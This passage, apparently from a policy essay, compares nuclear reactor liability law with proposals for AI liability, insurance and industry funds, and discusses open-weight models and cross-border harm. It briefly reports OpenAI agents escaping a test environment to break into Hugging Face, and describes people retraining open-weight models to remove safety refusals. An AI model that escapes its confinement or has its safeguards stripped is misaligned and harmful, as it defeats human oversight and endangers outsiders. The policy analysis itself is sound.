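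- better confinement would cost $2 billion a year, so it does nothing.

In a simplified version of Weil's plan, the courts would divide the $10 billion among the ten break-ins and charge the developer $1 billion for each, on top of the $10 million in compensation for each. The developer would owe $10.1 billion a year until its assets ran out, so it would be willing to pay $2 billion to stop the break-ins.

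The extra damages would apply only to the extent that the precautions that prevent the small accident also prevent the large one. A chatbot's invented refund policy would probably not qualify, because preventing such errors would do little to stop an agent from escaping. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks much closer to what Weil has in mind, since the harm was limited but OpenAI's models had escaped an environment meant to contain them.

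This would require a large change in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but didn't. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. The Constitution may also be an obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be lawful, and in the example they are 100 times the compensation.

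Trout raises this constitutional problem and three practical ones. Small accidents that reliably indicate a larger danger may be hard to find. Juries would guess inconsistently at how strongly the accidents and the danger were connected. Because the damages would be such an unclear signal, developers might decide that investing in good lawyers was safer than investing in good engineers.

The complaint about guesswork also applies to Trout's scheme, because his fee, like Weil's damages, depends on the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Trout would ask many experts before the training run, which should at least give every developer the same estimate. Weil's jury would know more about what the particular company had done wrong, but it would make its estimate only after an incident.

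Weil acknowledges that his plan would not work well if developers expected few warning shots, meaning small accidents that come before a large one. They may expect few from a model that helps someone create a pandemic. He also worries that developers would learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much to prevent a catastrophe, so he wants courts to look closely at whether the same precautions prevent both.

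To deal with companies that ignore the danger or don't expect warning shots, Weil would make insurance compulsory. The required coverage would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer could not train or release the model until an insurer agreed to cover it. Trout largely agrees with him on this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which Weil co-wrote, acknowledges that scholars disagree about punitive damages.

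Scholars also disagree more broadly about how much to rely on the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see lawsuits mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers create risks for other people.

Even if Weil is right about deterrence, his punitive damages would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. In the example, each company that suffered a $10 million break-in would receive more than $1 billion, with nothing set aside for the people harmed by a later disaster. A legislature could fix this by putting most of the money into a fund for future victims. Some American states already take a share of punitive damages.

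### Limited liability without a fund

Price-Anderson limited reactor operators' liability but required them to buy insurance, and Congress later made them commit to helping pay for one another's accidents. Some recent proposals would protect AI developers from liability but require much less of them in return.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that liability caps could encourage developers to adopt certified safety documentation voluntarily, and cites Price-Anderson as the model. The Act is weak support for this, because reactor operators needed a licence and had to meet the government's safety rules regardless of the cap.

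The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would give developers immunity for AI errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers disclose certain information. According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and could black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud, according to Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits*.

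Under the bill, if an AI tool missed a tumour on a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who introduced the bill, argues in her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that it would encourage safer AI and "doesn't create blanket immunity". But a doctor may have no way to notice a hidden flaw, even after reading the published documents. The bill is the reverse of Trout's rule, which makes the developer liable because it is in the best position to find such flaws.

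By April 2026, the RISE Act had no co-sponsors and had not advanced since Lummis introduced it, according to AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025). Even if enacted, it would matter little in a catastrophe, because most of the feared disasters don't involve a professional giving advice.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, deals directly with catastrophes. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Under the bill, qualifying developers would not be liable for "critical harms", such as mass deaths or injuries, unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing its safety plan and transparency reports. According to BillTrack50, it could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's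 safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

Here is what would happen if a developer's carelessness, short of recklessness, caused $10 billion of damage:

| Rule | What victims must prove about fault | What they can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Carelessness | Up to $10 billion, if the developer can pay |
| SB 3444, if the developer qualifies | Intent or recklessness | Nothing from the developer |
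| Price-Anderson, after a severe release from a large reactor | Nothing | $10 billion |

SB 3444 also has an odd effect on incentives, because it protects developers only against claims for the largest harms. A careless developer could owe damages for injuring one person but nothing for injuring a whole town. A supporter could reply that victims might never win a negligence case against a developer, and that the bill would at least get safety plans published. But a state can require developers to publish safety plans without taking away anyone's right to sue. The bill would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping rules, which would suit companies that want one national standard.

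Experts told Fortune (2026) that SB 3444 was a notably weak approach to corporate liability and was unlikely to pass. In April it was still in committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, in July. That law requires transparency and independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

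California's SB 813, from Senator Jerry McNerney, would have the state license private bodies to inspect and certify AI systems, and certification would protect a developer from some liability. This description comes from CSIS, which wrote while the bill's fate was still uncertain. CSIS favours licensed inspectors because they could tell insurers what developers are actually doing. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed one version of this idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

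Connecticut has already enacted a milder version. From July 2027 the state may license up to five inspection bodies in a voluntary pilot, and their approval will count as evidence in court. An approved developer could therefore still lose if the victim's evidence was stronger.

A full legal shield would remove most of the developer's financial reason to fix a danger that inspectors had missed. It would also give insurers a smaller role, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little need for liability insurance. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use safety standards and audits, but they warn against replacing liability insurance with "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard".

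## Where does the comparison between reactors and AI fail?

The comparison fails most seriously in two places. First, a developer that lets anyone download its model can't control what people then do with it, so a law that made developers pay for every resulting disaster would often hold them liable for disasters they could no longer prevent. Second, no fund can compensate people for a pandemic or for human extinction. Lawmakers could correct or design around most of the other differences. The original argument for a liability cap, that companies would not invest without one, is weak for AI.

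### Raising money

Congress capped reactor operators' liability largely to attract private companies that said they would otherwise stay away. AI already attracts private investment without a liability cap, so it doesn't need one for that purpose. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a *Financial Times* count that Tom's Hardware reported. Not all of it is for AI, but at that rate the four companies spend the equivalent of the whole $16.3 billion Price-Anderson fund about every eight days.

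AI developers are already investing without a cap on their liability, which removes the main historical reason for one. The reasons for compulsory insurance or an industry fund remain, because these protect victims however confident investors are. Congress also has less to bargain with. Reactor operators accepted insurance requirements, and later retrospective premiums, in return for protection they said they could not do without. AI developers are managing without it, though OpenAI's support for the Illinois liability bill suggests that they would still like to have it.

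Investors may be calm only because they doubt courts would hold a developer liable for a catastrophe. If Congress imposed strict liability, the risk would be much harder to ignore, especially for a company that depends on new investment. A liability cap might then matter more than it would now.

Defenders of the comparison also have other reasons for wanting a scheme like Price-Anderson. Trout wants a cap mainly because he thinks insurance would be unaffordable without one. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme modelled on the Act because insurers cannot price AI's risks in the usual way and victims still need compensation. Trout and colleagues are more worried about AI's customers than its developers, and cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI for fear of errors. Channelling would help those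 customers because victims could no longer sue them, but capping the developer's liability would not help them.

### Whose accident is it?

The Price-Anderson Act applies when there is a "nuclear incident". *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) explains that in 1988 a single kind of federal claim replaced the various state-law claims available to anyone harmed by one. The cap and the fund depend on the same term. The term works fairly well because a radiation release has a place and a time, and instruments can measure it. Even so, the cancer plaintiffs at Three Mile Island could not prove their doses.

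*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what would count as an AI incident. A statute could settle some of them by setting a threshold, such as $1 billion of damage. Deciding whose AI had caused the damage would be harder.

A developer that runs the model on its own computers is a lot like a reactor operator. OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could examine their records and turn them off.

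Open-weight models differ from reactors in that, once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves.

### An attack with a modified model

Suppose an American developer publishes a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. An anonymous programmer retrains it to stop refusing and posts the altered copy online. A small foreign company builds that copy into a tool for testing network security. A criminal gang uses the tool to break into a hospital chain through a software flaw the chain had neglected to fix. Hospitals close for weeks, and the harm to patients and other outsiders comes to $5 billion.

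The early steps are already common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people can retrain an open-weight model for harmful tasks, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks misuse. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The programmer might also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, because training on ordinary, harmless data can have that effect (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

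If the law channelled liability to the developer, its insurer would pay first and the other developers would share the rest. Here is what each party could have done, and whether it could pay:

| Party | How it could have prevented the attack | Could it pay $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Keep the weights private, or remove dangerous material before training | Perhaps |
| Anonymous programmer | Leave the safeguards alone | No |
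| Toolmaker | Check who its customers were | No |
| Gang | Not attack | Probably, but nobody can find it |
| Hospital chain | Fix the flaw | In part |

Nuclear law makes the operator liable partly because it controls the reactor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* explains that the international nuclear conventions make an operator liable even when terrorists cause the release. This is reasonable because the operator can guard the site. An AI developer is the obvious party to hold liable if the aim is to find someone with money, but it can't guard a model after publishing the weights. It can issue an improved version, but a gang using the original has no reason to install it.

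Liability therefore can't make the developer more careful after publication, because nothing the developer does then will make much difference, and an insurer can't reward it for good monitoring. The developer could also face claims for as long as anyone kept a copy. An operator can shut a reactor, remove the fuel and eventually leave the industry fund, but nobody can delete every copy of a file that thousands of people have saved. Insurers have lost heavily on this kind of open-ended risk before. Trout recounts that people exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s brought very costly claims decades later, when it was too late for higher premiums to change anyone's behaviour.

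Channelling would also release the toolmaker from liability. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of such an attack, and the toolmaker could prevent it by spending $100,000 a year on checking its customers. The checks would reduce expected harm by $5 million a year, far more than they cost, but a toolmaker with no liability would save no money by making them. Ordinary liability would hardly help if the toolmaker had only $20 million to lose, because the checks would then save it only $20,000 a year. It would probably make them only if a regulator or a compulsory insurer insisted.

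The patients would also have trouble with proof. At Three Mile Island, everyone knew which plant had released the radiation. After the cyberattack, the patients could show how they were harmed but might never learn which model the gang had used. Even if the police seized the gang's computers and identified the model, a court would normally ask whether the harm would have happened anyway. If several free models were equally good at hacking, the developer of any one of them could argue that the gang would otherwise have used a competitor's.

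### Can developers still prevent misuse?

Defenders of channelling can reply that the developer made the most important decision, which was to publish the model. Liability could make developers think harder about whether to publish a model and how to train it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material about biological threats from a model's training data and found that it was then much harder to give the model that knowledge by retraining it. Removing material will probably work less well for hacking, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to fix security flaws.

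*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open-weight models are not uniquely vulnerable, because researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid retraining service. But a company that sells such a service can inspect the training data and cut off a customer, so it still has the kind of control that makes channelling reasonable.

According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the European Union's revised product liability rules will make businesses that deploy modified models liable for them as products. That would make the toolmaker in the example responsible, which may be fairer, but it would not produce $5 billion.

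A law could apply channelling only to models that developers run themselves. But then a developer could escape liability by publishing a model's weights, which might make the public less safe. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. So if a developer had to insure a model with a dangerous ability, anyone might be able to download an uninsured model with the same ability within a year.

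### No licence to lose

Reactor operators must carry insurance to keep their licences, which the NRC can suspend or revoke. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gets much of its power from this requirement, because only its members can buy the necessary property insurance. But an AI developer that loses its insurance can keep operating.

As of early October 2026, no American regulator has comparable power over AI developers. Federal law does not require a licence to train or release a model. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described it as self-policing, and nobody can enforce it in court.

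State laws go a little further. California requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it can fine them up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits. Developers don't need permission from any of these states to operate, so the states have no permission to withdraw.

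The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes force a company to destroy a model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures, because the company had misled those users. But the commission has no general power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

The European Union comes closer. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, and it can ask them to withdraw a model from the European market. But companies do not need its approval to release a model, and the law does not require them to insure against catastrophes. China requires many companies to register AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public, but its reviews have mostly concerned the content that models produce.

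This is a serious gap for now, although legislation could close it. Reactor operators needed a licence only because Congress required one in 1954. A similar law could bar developers from releasing models above a certain capability level without insurance. The regulator would then need a standard for deciding which models were too dangerous. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set specific thresholds for open-weight models.

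Trout hopes that his proposed mutual insurer could supply much of the missing regulation by setting safety rules for every developer. He accepts that the nuclear version still relies on the government's power to revoke a company's licence if it won't follow the rules. Courts might help a little in the meantime, since an American judge or jury can treat a published safety standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

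### Models replaced within months

The NRC first licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and often extends the licence. An inspector who returns two years later finds much the same machine. An AI inspector may find that the company has replaced the model with one that has new abilities.

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies and raising the limits as they learn from claims. Trout and colleagues argue that AI agents are changing too fast for this. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years. An insurer might then have to price coverage for agents that can do three months' work using three-year-old claims from agents that could do an hour's work.

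Trout and his co-authors would rely less on past claims and more on testing each new system, much as security firms test a network by trying to break into it. This should help with known dangers. But Trout's review of insurance for terrorism, pandemics, cyberattacks and reactors found that insurers struggle with dangers nobody has thought of. Tests for those dangers are unlikely to exist. He also cites press reports of developers rushing safety tests or finishing them after release.

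Some kinds of inspection can still work even though AI models are replaced rapidly. Reactor insurers look mostly at how a company manages its plant, and an AI developer's methods for confining agents, restricting access and responding to warnings could stay in place through several generations of models. The problem at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant lay with its managers and operators, and an inspector could find the same problem at an AI company whatever model it was using.

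An AI developer that hosts its own model can also replace a faulty version for every customer almost at once, while a utility may need months to modify a reactor. Reactor designs are somewhat less settled than they were, however. In *Rethinking Nuclear Liability in the Age of Small Modular Reactors*, Klesmith (2026) argues that the new designs have strained the liability rules. She criticizes the many courts that let federal safety standards override state law when they decide whether a nuclear company was at fault.

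### The same fault at every company

The nuclear industry fund depends on payments from companies that were not involved in the accident. A similar fund for AI could fail if the companies' products shared a fault, because that fault could ruin the companies that are supposed to pay. Insurers already worry about a related risk, that one faulty model could harm thousands of their customers.

Reactors have a milder version of this problem. After Fukushima, nearly all of Japan's reactors closed for several years, so other utilities had to contribute to the compensation while most of their own reactors earned nothing. The leading AI developers all train their models partly by rewarding answers that people, or other AI systems, have rated highly. If a disaster showed that such training could not keep agents under control, customers would have reason to distrust every developer.

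Suppose six developers each owe $2.5 billion to a $15 billion fund, and three of them depend on investors for cash. A disaster at one company frightens investors away from all six. If those three cannot pay, the victims get $7.5 billion.

A shared fault also makes a second disaster more likely. If each of the six developers has an independent 1 in 100 chance of a disaster each year, the chance that two or more will have one in the same year is about 0.15%. If the 1 in 100 chance instead comes from a fault that would cause disasters at all six together, the chance is 1%, nearly seven times as high. Inspectors on loan from other developers might overlook the fault, because they would have learned to trust the same methods.

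This is a serious weakness in retrospective premiums, but developers could pay into the fund in advance. At an interest rate of 7%, setting aside $2.5 billion would cost each company about $175 million a year. Trout suggests that paying upfront would also give developers more reason to watch one another, since retrospective premiums alone did not lead utilities to do so before Three Mile Island. Outside investors or the government could provide a further layer of coverage that did not depend on AI companies' finances.

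Because developers share methods, one discovery can also make every developer's models safer. Trout argues that companies spend too little on safety research because competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covered all the companies would benefit from lower losses at any of them, so it would have more reason to fund the research. He doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that wouldn't make its customers' existing products safer.

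### When compensation is impossible

A reactor accident can do only so much harm, because the reactor holds a finite amount of fuel and a limited number of people live within reach of a release. A disaster that begins with AI may have no comparable limit. An engineered pathogen, for example, can keep spreading from person to person. For the largest disasters, the half of the nuclear scheme that compensates victims fails completely. Trout argues for the nuclear model only for insurable catastrophes.

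A bond that a company forfeits if it causes harm can still make people careful before a disaster, even if nobody could collect the money afterwards. But if the disaster would kill everyone, the threat of also losing money gives them no further reason to be careful. Only payments due before the disaster can help then, such as insurance premiums, fees for training dangerous models or damages for smaller accidents.

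AI developers also have a reason to hurry that reactor operators do not. Suppose a company believes that skipping six months of tests would raise its chance of winning a $1 trillion market by five percentage points, an expected gain of $50 billion. If skipping the tests also raised its chance of losing a $20 billion bond by five points, the expected loss would be only $1 billion. A utility that skipped six months of safety work might gain half a year's electricity sales, roughly $175 million for a large reactor.

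In a 2025 article, Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He had assumed in earlier work that companies' limited assets were the main problem, and he was surprised to conclude that they were not. He now puts more weight on the race for customers and on founders' overconfidence.

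His answer is an insurer that would pay for accidents but not share in the rewards, and so would have no reason to accept more danger for an earlier release. That makes sense if the insurer can delay the release, and if the tests it requires for accidents it can cover also detect the risk of accidents too large for it to cover. Otherwise the nuclear model would do little about the worst dangers, and governments would have to restrict the dangerous work directly.

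### Harm in other countries

A Price-Anderson claim goes to one American court and draws on one American fund. Most people harmed by an American reactor would live in the United States, whereas a popular AI model has users almost everywhere.

Reactor accidents can cross borders too, and governments took a long time to agree on how to handle this. The Paris Convention of 1960 now requires at least €1.5 billion in coverage per accident, with €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from its government and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each country choose its own limits. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, the two systems operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other. China still belongs to neither convention.

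Suppose an American fund for AI accidents holds $15 billion, and a model does $30 billion of damage in the United States and $70 billion elsewhere. If everyone can claim, victims receive 15 cents for each dollar of damage, which Congress might find hard to defend to American voters. If only Americans can claim, they receive 50 cents for each dollar, but foreign courts would have little reason to respect the American cap. Those courts could order the developer to pay from its assets in their own countries, which could push its total liability above the cap.

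Some disasters would involve a foreign developer with no U.S. assets for a court to seize. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests that rivals such as the United States and China are unlikely to agree readily on a shared scheme, because each may prefer to protect its own industry and let other countries bear the damage.

But governments have cooperated on compensation when they badly wanted to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* suggests AI would be a harder case because private companies would receive much of the benefit.

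A country could also act alone by requiring foreign developers to carry insurance before they sell services there. This would work for a company that wants local customers and has to keep its service running, but not for an open-weight model that people can download from abroad.

### What does carry over

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power most in how the industry is organised. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so an insurer or industry body could afford to inspect each one closely. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies above about $100 million already get much more attention than smaller ones. A $2 billion policy would easily justify a permanent team of specialists.

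Most AI expertise is also inside the companies, so an AI inspectorate could borrow researchers from developers, as INPO borrows utility employees. But it would have less settled knowledge to work with than INPO does. Trout notes that researchers began developing some of the main methods for testing and controlling AI agents only in the past few years.

AI companies also share a reputation, as nuclear utilities do. Trout points out that the major nuclear accidents strengthened anti-nuclear movements as far away as Germany and Switzerland. A serious AI accident could likewise lead to strict rules or lost customers for every developer, so even a selfish company has a reason to care about its competitors' safety.

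Even well-intentioned developers could release a dangerous design by mistake. Suppose ten developers independently examine such a design, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one will release it is about 40%. Sharing test results before release would help, and developers could do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trout thinks the forum is still very far from resembling INPO.

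AI developers' reputations may be less closely tied together than those of reactor operators were. Utilities in 1979 mostly served their own regions and did not compete for customers, while an AI developer might gain business from a competitor's smaller accidents. Developers may also expect the government to rescue them if it considers AI essential to the economy or national security.
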